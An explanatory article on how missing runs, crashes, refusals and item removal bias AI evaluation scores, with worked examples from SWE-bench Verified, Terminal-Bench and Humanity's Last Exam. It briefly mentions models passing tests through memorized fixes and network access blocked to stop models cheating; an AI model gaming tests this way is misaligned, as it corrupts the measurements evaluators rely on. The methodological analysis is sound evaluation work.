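# Survivorship and selection bias in AI safety evaluation results

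## How missing results bias a reported score

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do harmful things, or is inclined to, such as breaking into a computer network or going along with a dangerous request. Developers, government institutes and independent testers usually publish the result as a percentage, which includes only the attempts that someone started, finished, graded and kept. If the missing attempts would have scored differently on average, the published percentage is systematically too high or too low, an error statisticians call selection bias. Survivorship bias is the special case in which an average includes only the cases that lasted to the end of some process. For example, the average return of the mutual funds open today overstates the industry's performance because it leaves out the funds that closed, many of them after doing badly.

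An item, or task, is one question or problem in a test set, and a run, or episode, is one attempt by a model at one item. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs it on the items and records what happens. A missing result is a planned run that has no valid grade, even if the harness stored a number in its place.

### From item pool to published number

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe an evaluation pipeline as a measuring instrument made up of inputs, a way of running the model and a grading logic. They warn that a failure may reflect a broken harness or an ambiguous task rather than the model's ability. Their warning is about wrong grades, but a fault at any stage of the pipeline can also mean that no grade is produced.

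Evaluators choose which items to use from a pool, and may drop those that are ambiguous, faulty or too expensive to run. Dropped items leave no gap in the run log because nobody planned runs for them, so counting the gaps later will not find them. The harness then tries to start the planned runs, but some never start because a container (the sealed-off virtual computer in which an agent works) fails to build or the model's API rejects the request.

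In runs that do start, the model may finish, it may decline the task (a model refusal), or the test equipment may break (an infrastructure failure). If time runs out first, the run is a censored observation, meaning that it was stopped before its outcome was known. It shows only that success would have taken longer than the time allowed.

A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then scores the output. The grader can also fail, for example on output it cannot parse. Evaluators then exclude runs they consider invalid, sometimes after seeing the grades, and average the rest. A missing result may not be visible by this stage. For example, if the harness recorded a zero for a run that was never graded, that zero looks the same in the results file as a zero for a task the model failed.

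In an invented example, an evaluator plans 200 runs. The grader runs on 150 of them, and 90 of those pass. The other 50 runs have no grade because 20 crashed, 15 timed out and 15 ended in a refusal. The graded fraction, the share of planned runs on which the grader ran, is 75%. The complete-case score, which counts only graded runs, is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

The score on all 200 runs would be 45% (90 passes) if every missing run had failed and 70% (140 passes) if every one had passed. This worst-case range assumes only that each missing run would have either passed or failed.

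### The size of the bias

The gap between the complete-case score and the true score follows from a single line of algebra. Write G for the mean score of the graded runs, M for the mean score that the missing runs would have had, and w for the missing share, the fraction of planned runs that are missing. The true score T is the average of the two groups, each counted by its size:

T = (1 − w) × G + w × M

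Subtract both sides from G and rearrange:

G − T = w × (G − M)

The bias in the reported score is w × (G − M), where w is the share of runs that are missing, G is the pass rate of the graded runs, and M is the pass rate the missing runs would have had. In the 200-run example, w is 0.25 and G is 60%. If 10 of the 50 missing runs would have passed, M is 20%, so the bias is 0.25 × 40 = 10 percentage points and the true score is 50%.

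M, the score the missing runs would have received, is undefined until the evaluator specifies the estimand, which is the exact quantity the score is meant to estimate, including how crashes, timeouts and refusals count. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model, as sold, completes a task can count a refusal as a failure, so it is no longer missing. But the same refusal provides very little information to an evaluator who wants to know what the model is able to do.

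Survey statisticians have long used this identity, since people who ignore a questionnaire pose the same problem as runs that crash. The course notes *Effects of Nonresponse* work through a postal survey of 3,116 fruit growers in which, unusually, the number of trees was on record for every grower. The 300 growers who answered the first mailing had 456 trees on average. After three mailings, 1,277 growers had answered, and their average was about 385. The 1,839 who never answered averaged 290, and the true average for all growers was 329. The identity multiplies the missing share (0.59) by the difference between the two groups' averages (95 trees) to give an error of 56 trees, which matches the actual error of 385 minus 329. An evaluator whose runs crash knows the missing share and the average score of the completed runs, but not the average score the crashed runs would have had.

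The bias can never exceed the missing share, because scores run from 0 to 100% and G and M can therefore differ by at most 100 points. If an evaluation loses 2% of its runs, the missing results can bias its score by at most 2 points. The worst-case range is as wide as the missing share, so it spans 25 points in the example.

Below that ceiling, the missing share is a poor guide to the actual bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter on falling response rates in American social surveys, cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias. The bias also depends on how much the missing people differ from those who respond. Following up with nonrespondents can reduce it, as it did with the fruit growers, where the error fell from 127 trees after one mailing to 56 after three. But the chapter also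 reports evidence that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may increase the bias in some estimates.

The number of runs does not appear in the identity, so running more trials does not remove the bias. Suppose again that the true score in the example is 50%. With 150 graded runs, the usual 95% margin for sampling error puts the score between about 52% and 68%. If the evaluator plans 20,000 runs instead, and a quarter still go missing for the same reasons, the margin shrinks to less than one point either side of 60%. The estimate then looks very precise but is still 10 points too high.

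### Three kinds of missingness

Whether G and M differ depends on why results go missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing.

Results are missing completely at random when the chance that a result is missing is unrelated to anything about the item or the outcome. Suppose the harness runs items in a shuffled order and a power cut stops the ten runs in progress. The graded runs are then a random sample of the planned ones, so G and M differ only by chance, and the missing results only make the sample smaller.

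Results are missing at random when missingness depends only on recorded facts, such as the item's topic, and not on the outcome once these are known. This would be true if cryptography items needed more memory than the rest, so that their containers crashed more often, but crashes within cryptography were equally likely for runs that would have passed and runs that would have failed. Despite the name, the complete-case score, which averages only the graded runs, can still be badly biased. If cryptography makes up half the items, passes 30% of the time and loses half its runs, while the other half passes 80% of the time and loses none, the graded runs average 63% but the true score is 55%. Because graded and missing runs are alike within each topic, an analyst who knows the topics can correct the total by weighting each topic's pass rate by its share of the items.

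The third kind is missing not at random, where whether a result is missing depends on the unseen outcome itself, even after the analyst accounts for recorded facts. Timeouts are a likely example. Suppose an agent attempts two items with the same topic and rated difficulty. It finds the bug in one within ten minutes, but makes no progress on the other before the time limit ends the run, which would probably have failed anyway. The missing runs are therefore disproportionately failures, and nothing recorded in the log explains the difference.

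Let R be 1 when a run has a grade and 0 when the grade is missing, let Y be the outcome, and let X be the recorded facts. If grades are missing completely at random, P(R = 1 | X, Y) is constant. If they are missing at random, it equals P(R = 1 | X). If they are missing not at random, it still depends on Y after conditioning on X.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that authors had used "missing at random" for two different conditions, one about the pattern of gaps that actually occurred and a stronger one about every pattern that could have occurred. They describe an exchange of letters over a dataset with no gaps, in which one statistician held that the data were missing at random and another held that they were not, since a value's chance of being recorded depended on the value. The stronger condition is more useful for evaluations,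 because a harness that tends to lose failing runs still has that tendency on a night when it happens to lose none. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, also adopt the stronger condition because, unlike the weaker one, it guarantees that estimates settle on the right value as data accumulate.

The same type of event, such as a safety refusal, can be treated as either kind of missingness. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated missing answers to test a method for estimating model ability. They listed safety refusals, rate limits and slow connections among the causes of answers missing completely at random. For the not-at-random case, they deleted every wrong answer to selected items, citing items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as one motivation.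 Both simulations are reasonable, but they affect a complete-case score differently. The random deletions leave the score roughly unchanged, while the selective deletions raise it because only correct answers to the affected items remain.

### Why the graded runs cannot settle the matter

An analyst can sometimes rule out that results are missing completely at random by checking whether crashes cluster in one topic. It is harder to tell missing at random from missing not at random, as the 200-run example shows. If all 200 items share one topic and one difficulty rating, those recorded facts don't help an analyst choose between two possible explanations for the 50 missing runs.

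| | Missing runs are like the graded ones | Failing runs go missing more often |
|---|---|---|
| Missing runs that would have passed | 30 | 10 |
| Missing runs that would have failed | 20 | 40 |
| Share of all passes that went missing | 25% | 10% |
| Share of all failures that went missing | 25% | 40% |
| True score | 60% | 50% |

Under both accounts, the log contains 90 passes, 60 failures and 50 missing results. The columns differ only in numbers nobody observed, so no statistic computed from the log can be evidence for one column over the other.

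Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, that any model in which missingness depends on the unseen outcome has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data exactly as well. Any model of incomplete data splits into a part that describes the observed values and the pattern of gaps, and a part that describes the unseen values given the observed ones. The data can test only the first part. An analyst can therefore keep the first part of a fitted model and replace the second with the version that missing at random implies. The new model makes different predictions about the unseen values.

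Analysts can still fit a not-at-random model, but its answer comes largely from its assumptions rather than the data. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism in an Internet based smoking cessation trial* estimated how strongly the trial's yes-or-no outcome affected whether that outcome was recorded. The estimate was 1.56 on the log-odds scale with a standard error of 3.54, which is compatible with a very large effect in either direction. Even that estimate depended on assuming a particular form for the equation.

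Any argument that results are missing at random therefore has to rest on evidence from outside the grades. Mathur and colleagues argue that investigators should justify the assumption by the specific mechanisms that make data go missing. For an evaluator, that means reading the crash logs to find out whether the container crashed because a host machine failed or because the model had filled its disk with a hopeless brute-force search. Knowing the cause can justify a correction based on a model of missingness, or bounds tighter than the worst-case range.

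### Which way the error points

Leaving out the missing runs amounts to assuming that they would have passed at the same rate as the completed ones. If the complete-case score is 60%, filling in the 50 gaps with 30 passes and 20 failures would give the same score. The common alternative is to record every missing run as "did not succeed", and the effect of that choice depends on what the test is for.

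If the 200 runs measure a skill such as repairing software, storing the missing results as failures lowers the score from 60% to 45% and makes the model look weaker. Suppose instead that each run is an attempt to trick an agent into carrying out a harmful instruction, and the score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Storing the missing results as "did not succeed" still lowers the score from 60% to 45%, but now the model looks safer.

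Storing missing runs as failures never makes the score too high. The stored score is (1 − w) × G, where w is the share of runs that are missing and G is the success rate of the graded runs. It is below the true score by w × M, where M is the success rate the missing runs would have had. If M is 20% in the example, the stored score is 5 points too low, while the complete-case score, which leaves the missing runs out, is 10 points too high. The two errors are equal when M is half of G, or 30% in the example. If M is higher than that, the complete-case score is more accurate.

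Which end of the worst-case range is cautious also depends on what the developer wants to show. A claim that a model is good at repairing software should hold even at 45%, while a claim that a model resists attack should hold even at 70%, the score if every missing attempt had worked. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into networks, are easy to get wrong because they look like skill tests, and evaluators may score them the same way. Counting a crash as a failure seems strict when deciding whether a model deserves credit, but it is lenient when deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release, because crashes in an unreliable harness lower the score and make the model look safer.

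## Removing items from the test set

Evaluators can change a score before running any model by changing which items are in the test set. They mainly drop items that won't run on their equipment, are defective (for example, have a wrong answer key), are solved by every current model, or are refused by models. Dropped items don't appear in the run log, so evaluators can report that they graded 100% of the items even after removing a tenth of the original test set.

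The formula for missing runs, w × (G − M), also gives the change in score when an evaluator removes items, with M now the pass rate on the removed items. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items and the evaluator removes ten.

| Why the ten items go | Passes among the ten | Score on the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| They will not run here, but are otherwise typical | 6 (if they had run) | 60.0% |
| They are defective and reject every answer | 0 | 66.7% |
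| Every current model solves them | 10 | 55.6% |
| This model refuses them, and refusals count as failures | 0 | 66.7% |
| Other models refuse them, but this one tries | 8 | 57.8% |

If no answer can pass the ten removed items, 66.7% is the better estimate of what the model can do, so a higher score after a removal does not prove manipulation.

### The subsets of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 as a cleaned version of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. It was using SWE-bench to judge how autonomously its models could act, which is a risk category in its safety policy. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it is.

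OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 items from the original benchmark, with three developers judging each one. OpenAI discarded an item if any of the three saw a serious problem, such as a vague issue report or tests that required something the report didn't mention. This removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

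Part of the rise could come from easier items. About 22% of the original items would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the new set. OpenAI therefore compared pass rates within bands of similar estimated difficulty, which would not change if the screening had only increased the share of easy items. The rates rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, but the developers could still have flagged the trickier items within each band. If GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 31.7% of items that survived and 16% overall, it must have passed about 8% of the discarded ones. Some of those were evidently solvable, which fits OpenAI's view that its rule was probably overzealous.

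The screening also changed what the benchmark measures. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that it now covers clearly written reports with well-defined solutions, while working engineers often face unclear reports with no well-defined solution.

Several evaluators have since cut the 500 items further. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later got all 500 to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its servers. Some of those 16 have tests that need network access, which Epoch blocks to stop models from cheating, and others require software versions that conflict with one another.

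According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, these exclusions hardly matter. The 16 items make up 3.2% of the benchmark, so even a model that failed only those items would gain just 3.2 points from their removal. At least one run on the benchmark's public leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16. GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 items.

The GPT-5 Mini comparison is the most informative of these. It implies that the model passed about 10 of the 16 items, or 63%, which is close to its pass rate on the rest. But it covers only one model, and the five items that no run had solved could matter more for a stronger one. If those five are impossible, keeping them takes a full percentage point off the score of a model that solves everything else. That is more than the 0.8-point gap between first and third place in September 2026 on the *SWE-bench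 Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent testing company that ran all 500 items. The top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 and lists the 23 omitted items. Seven of them come from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from the web framework Django, although Django supplies nearly half of the benchmark. The omitted items are therefore not a random sample, and GPT-5 might not have passed them at its usual rate.

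GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 items is probably an average over several runs, because no whole number of passes gives that figure. 357 passes would round to 74.8% and 358 to 75.1%. The average is equivalent to about 357.3 passes. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted items, it would have scored 71.5% on the full 500, and if it had passed them all, 76.1%. A competitor that scored between those two figures on all 500 items could be better or worse than GPT-5.

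The comparison with OpenAI's earlier model o3 is more reliable, because the company omitted the same 23 items for both models. On the remaining 477 items, GPT-5 leads by 5.8 points, 74.9% to 69.1%. Even if o3 had passed all 23 omitted items and GPT-5 had passed none, GPT-5 would still lead by 0.9 points on the full 500.

The omitted items also cannot fully explain why Vals AI measured GPT-5 at 69.0% on the full set, which is 2.5 points below the bottom of the worst-case range. Vals AI used a minimal harness with a single tool, while OpenAI added a prompt that told the model to verify its solutions thoroughly.

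### Why unsolved items are rich in defects

Evaluators who suspect a benchmark usually start with the items that strong models fail. Defective items collect there, and Bayes' rule shows how fast. Let d be the share of items that are defective, f the share of defective items that a model passes anyway, and s the share of sound items it passes. Then

P(defective | unsolved) = d(1 − f) / [d(1 − f) + (1 − d)(1 − s)]

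If 30 of 500 test items (6%) are defective and models pass 5% of those by luck, an average of 28.5 defective items stay unsolved. A model that solves 90% of the 470 sound items leaves 47 of them unsolved, so defective items make up 38% of its failures. A model that solves 98% of the sound items leaves only 9.4 unsolved, which raises the defective share to 75% even though the benchmark is the same.

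The 6% comes from Brand and Denain, who looked at the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard in June 2025. Of the 500 items, 85 were solved by none of the five. They read 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 items are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They got 10% when they also applied the rate to items that only one or two of the submissions had solved.

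OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit. OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one item import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the bug report.

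The audit and the 6% estimate cannot both be right, because 6% of the benchmark is thirty items, which could make up at most 22% of the 138. The 82 items the audit found defective are alone 16.4% of the benchmark. With d at 16.4%, f still at 5% and s at 90%, the formula gives a defective share of 65%, fairly close to what the engineers found. Bayes' rule can therefore account for the audit reasonably well, but only if defects are much more common than Brand and Denain estimated. Deciding whether a report is too vague takes judgement, and a larger team with more time may have found more to object to.

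The 59.4% figure applies only to the items that o3 struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 items. If 59.4% of those were flawed too, o3 would have had to consistently solve about 215 items that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible because of their flaws. Some of the 362 may still be flawed in a different way, with tests so lax that they accept a wrong fix. An audit of failures will miss these items because they are recorded as successes, so removing items based on such an audit can be expected to raise scores.

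Newer models' results also undermine the assumption that models rarely pass defective items. If the 82 items were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard, so it passed at least 67 of them, unless someone had repaired the tests in the meantime. Memorization probably explains some of this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items its reviewers had thought almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning, including the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for at least some items.

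If models pass 80% of defective items rather than 5%, the defective share of the failures in the earlier example drops from 75% to 39%. Searching the failures is then a much less efficient way to find defects, and a pass on a defective item is more likely to come from a leaked solution than from skill.

### Repairing items instead of deleting them

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. Its developers reviewed the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and tried to exploit them before release, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 tasks, including 19 hard ones. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. In 12, something the task depended on, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Eight had environment faults, such as too little memory, and some tasks had more than one kind of defect.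 The researchers repaired all 28 and released the result as version 2.1.

They then ran 19 agents, each a pairing of a model with a harness, on both versions. Some agents gained more than 10 points and some moved by up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates. On these, the agents had often been producing valid solutions that the old version marked as failures. The largest jump, from 5% to 80%, was on a task to write a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program.

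The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Making hard tasks solvable barely helps an agent that rarely solves hard tasks, and some repairs made the tests stricter. On a typesetting task, a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad output. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53% to 37%. Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, although several of the drops are small enough to be due to chance.

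Deleting the 28 tasks would have raised scores more than repairing them did. Their average pass rate was 35% before the repairs and 48% after them. An agent that matched those averages and scored 60% on version 2.0 as a whole would score about 64% with the tasks repaired and about 72% with them deleted. The 28 tasks are harder than the other 61 even when they work properly, so most of the increase from deletion would come from making the test easier.

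Deletion also depends on knowing which items are defective. Buchanan and colleagues used AI auditors to flag suspect tasks and compared the flags with the final list of repairs. The auditors flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were on the list, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Deleting every flagged task would have removed 15 that needed no repair and left in 8 that did.

Repairing an item also has a drawback, because it can change what the agent has to do. When the Chinese AI developer Z.ai published an earlier corrected version of Terminal-Bench, it fixed mismatches between instructions and tests by adding the tests' requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the tests to accept any correct solution, reasoning that telling an agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer.

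### Dropping saturated and refused tasks

The Terminal-Bench developers fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0, but they also deleted eight:

| Reason for removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Saturation | 2 |
| Refusals | 2 |
| Public solutions | 2 |
| Unresolved quality or platform-compatibility problems | 2 |

Under one definition, a task is saturated when every model in the latest generation of every model family solves it five times out of five. Such a task no longer helps rank new models, but it still helps compare them with old ones, and removing it distorts that comparison.

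If a benchmark of 100 tasks drops 20 saturated ones, a new model that passed 70 tasks, including all 20, falls from 70% to 62.5%. An old model that passed 40 tasks, including 10 of the 20, falls from 40% to 37.5%, so the new model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 25. If the old model had passed all 20, it would fall to 25% and the lead would grow to 37.5 points. Removing two tasks has a much smaller effect than removing 20, but the losses add up if the developers prune the benchmark at every release. A chart that joins the published scores of successive versions will then understate progress, because the newest models' scores exclude saturated tasks that counted toward their predecessors' scores.

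If refusals count as failures, dropping refused tasks helps developers whose models refused them and hurts developers whose models completed them and would lose those passes. It would also make a trend toward more refusals harder to see in the scores. Safety evaluators have another reason to object, because the tasks that models refuse are likely to resemble misuse, and such tasks often test the abilities evaluators most want to measure.

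The developers moved straight from version 3.0 to 4.0 to signal that old scores no longer carry over. Under their numbering rule, a change in the first digit means everyone has to rerun the benchmark, a change in the second means existing runs only need regrading, and a change in the third leaves scores valid. Version 4.0 also gave agents more time and different computing resources, so recalculating old scores on the remaining tasks would not make them comparable with new ones.

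### Keeping only the items that models fail

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, filtered in the opposite direction. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. The system rejected questions the models got right, although a multiple-choice question could proceed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

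A question with a wrong answer key almost always gets through such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly does not match the key. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and that nearly all of these survived. They would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%. As in the earlier Bayes calculation, the share rises because the filter discards sound questions that models can solve. Contributors could also reword a question until the models failed, for example by making it ambiguous.

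Human review could have removed the questions with wrong answers, but it was brief. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The article covers an audit in which FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and found about 29% incorrect or misleading. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer given was oganesson, but scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element is predicted to be a solid.

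The organisers responded with their own review. A revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) put expert disagreement on a biology, chemistry and health subset at about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how strictly each team judged. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, in which mathematics is the largest subject.

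For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised and certified 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the corrected errors account for the entire gain, they affected roughly a sixth to a third of the questions.

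The verification may introduce its own bias. The researchers, who work at the AI developer Alibaba, gave each question to several leading models eight times and used the responses to help judge whether the answer key was right. Human experts made the final decision, but a sound question that every model fails would look more suspicious than one that models can solve. The verification could therefore partly reverse the original filter and leave a set that is slightly too easy.

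Scores on the exam also depend on when a developer ran it. After the release, Scale AI, one of the two organisers, offered rewards for finding errors and published a cleaned version. OpenAI notes that its GPT-5 results differ slightly from figures it published earlier, because those runs used an older version of the exam.

Filtering also handicaps the models used as the filter, even after the answer keys are corrected. Suppose two equally able models can each answer 30 of 100 sound questions, with 15 in common. If the organiser drops every question that the first model answers correctly, 70 remain. The first model now scores 0%, and the second scores 15 out of 70, or 21%.

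In practice the filter models score slightly above zero, because their answers vary between runs and they sometimes get a question right the second time. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. It reports that models available before the release scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.5% (DeepSeek R1, tested only on the text questions). Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Some of that increase would have appeared even if models had not improved, because nobody had removed the questions that the later models could answer.

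It is hard to tell how much of the later models' higher scores is due to the filter. Claude 4 Sonnet also came out after the release and scored only 7.8%, against 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so models that were not used in the filter did not always score much higher. Models from one developer may fail on many of the same questions, and a filter built on the older model would then lower its successor's score too. Developers of the later models also had access to the public questions during training, which could have raised those models' scores regardless of the filter.

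## Crashed runs, exclusions and reruns

Some runs crash even when the test set is sound. The container may run out of memory, the network may drop, or the model's API may stop responding. The evaluator can exclude the crashed run from the average, rerun it until it finishes, or count it as a failure.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at similar tasks. In half of them it takes a memory-heavy approach, which crashes 40% of the time and passes 80% of the time when it finishes. In the other half it takes a light approach, which never crashes and passes 40% of the time. If the equipment never failed, the agent would pass 400 heavy attempts and 200 light ones, or 60% of the total. On the real equipment, 200 heavy attempts crash. The agent passes 240 of the remaining 300 heavy attempts and 200 of the light ones, for a total of 440.

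| Policy for crashes | Passes | Runs counted | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 440 | 800 | 55% | Pass rate of attempts that finish on this equipment |
| Rerun until all finish | 550 | 1,000 | 55% | The same |
| Count as failures | 440 | 1,000 | 44% | Share of attempts that finish and pass on this equipment |
| (No crashes) | 600 | 1,000 | 60% | Pass rate on equipment that never fails |

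For a company that plans to run the agent in the same containers, 44% is the relevant figure. If the task is breaking into a network, 60% is more relevant, because an attacker whose machine runs out of memory can rent one with more. Counting crashes as failures would then understate the attacker's chance of success by 16 points.

Researchers use all three policies. *Group of Skills* (2026) mostly drops runs that end in API outages or environment crashes. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reruns or flags them, and labels a result "not comparable" if the failures recur. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, drops ungraded runs from some analyses and counts them as failures in another. Only 11 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments had no grade, so the choice could change their overall score by at most about half a point.

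### Why rerunning does not remove the bias

Rerunning crashed runs until they finish gives every planned run a grade, but the expected score is the same as if the crashed runs were dropped. A rerun starts from scratch and the agent chooses its approach again, so light attempts, which are less likely to pass, replace many of the crashed heavy ones. Of the 200 reruns in the example, about 100 will be heavy. Forty of those crash again, and the other 60 produce 48 passes. The 100 light reruns produce 40 passes. The total is 88 passes in 160 finished reruns, or 55% again, and every later round has the same expected score.

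Rerunning corrects the mix of items, because even crash-prone ones, such as the cryptography items in the earlier example, end up with their full number of grades, but it cannot correct for a link between crashing and how the agent tackled a particular item.

The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a widely used open-source evaluation framework. The *Handling Errors* section of Inspect's documentation warns that retries can distort results, because inputs that trigger a bug in the agent get more chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check that retried samples do not score very differently from the others. That check can reveal that crash-prone items are unusually hard or easy, but it would not detect the problem in the example above. There, reruns and runs that finished the first time both pass 55% of the time, because both groups exclude attempts that crashed.

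The bias can also go the other way. If the heavy approach passed only 20% of the time, the overall pass rate would be 30% without crashes, but 32.5% if crashed runs were dropped or rerun. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of agents playing puzzle games, gives a different reason to expect an upward bias. Agents that struggle take longer, so a service outage or host failure is more likely to interrupt them. Replacing only the interrupted runs would therefore tend to discard low-scoring ones.

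The study ran 25 games as a block and, if any game had an unrecoverable technical failure, discarded the whole block and started again. This happened once, when a host machine rebooted before more than half the games had finished. Starting again was a good response to a one-off event like that because it discarded the quick successes along with the slow games. It would not help with recurring crashes that affect each run independently. A block with no crashes contains only runs that happened to survive, so in the worked example it would still average 55%. It would also take many restarts, since only about one block in 265 would get through 25 runs without a crash.

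Resuming a crashed run from a saved state is better, because the agent keeps the approach it had chosen. If the evaluator resumed the 200 crashed heavy attempts on a machine with enough memory, 160 would pass and the score would be 60%. Inspect has an option to save a run's state periodically for this purpose, as UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* explains.

Resumed runs may get extra time. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up scientific software. They resumed some interrupted runs with the session history intact but a new eight-hour limit. In an early batch of results, 10 of the 91 resumed runs took more than eight hours in total.

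### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an experiment on how much scores depend on computing resources. Anthropic reported that it had noticed its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

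Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed that amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

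| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About +2 points (within noise) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Between the first two settings in the table, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score rose only slightly. Anthropic says this is because most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, since the agent was not heading toward a correct solution. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because if half of the rescued runs had passed, the score would have risen by just under 2 points, which is about what happened. The explanation therefore depends on what Anthropic saw in the runs themselves.

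If it is right, counting those crashes as failures was close to correct, and dropping or rerunning them would have inflated the score. For example, a model's score would rise from 60% to 63.7% if the evaluator dropped the 5.8% of runs that crashed, even if all of those runs would have failed anyway.

Above three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an error had passed, the score would have risen by only 1.6 points, so most of the rise must come from runs that would not have been logged as infrastructure errors under the tighter limit. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. Counting crashes therefore understates the effect of a memory limit.

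One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, closely resembles the worked example. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

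The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit far enough above the guaranteed amount to prevent most crashes, but not so far that the score changes significantly. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that limit was about three times the recommended resources. The developers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set resources for version 4.0, and report that most of the remaining errors are refusals or runs that exceeded the output token limit.

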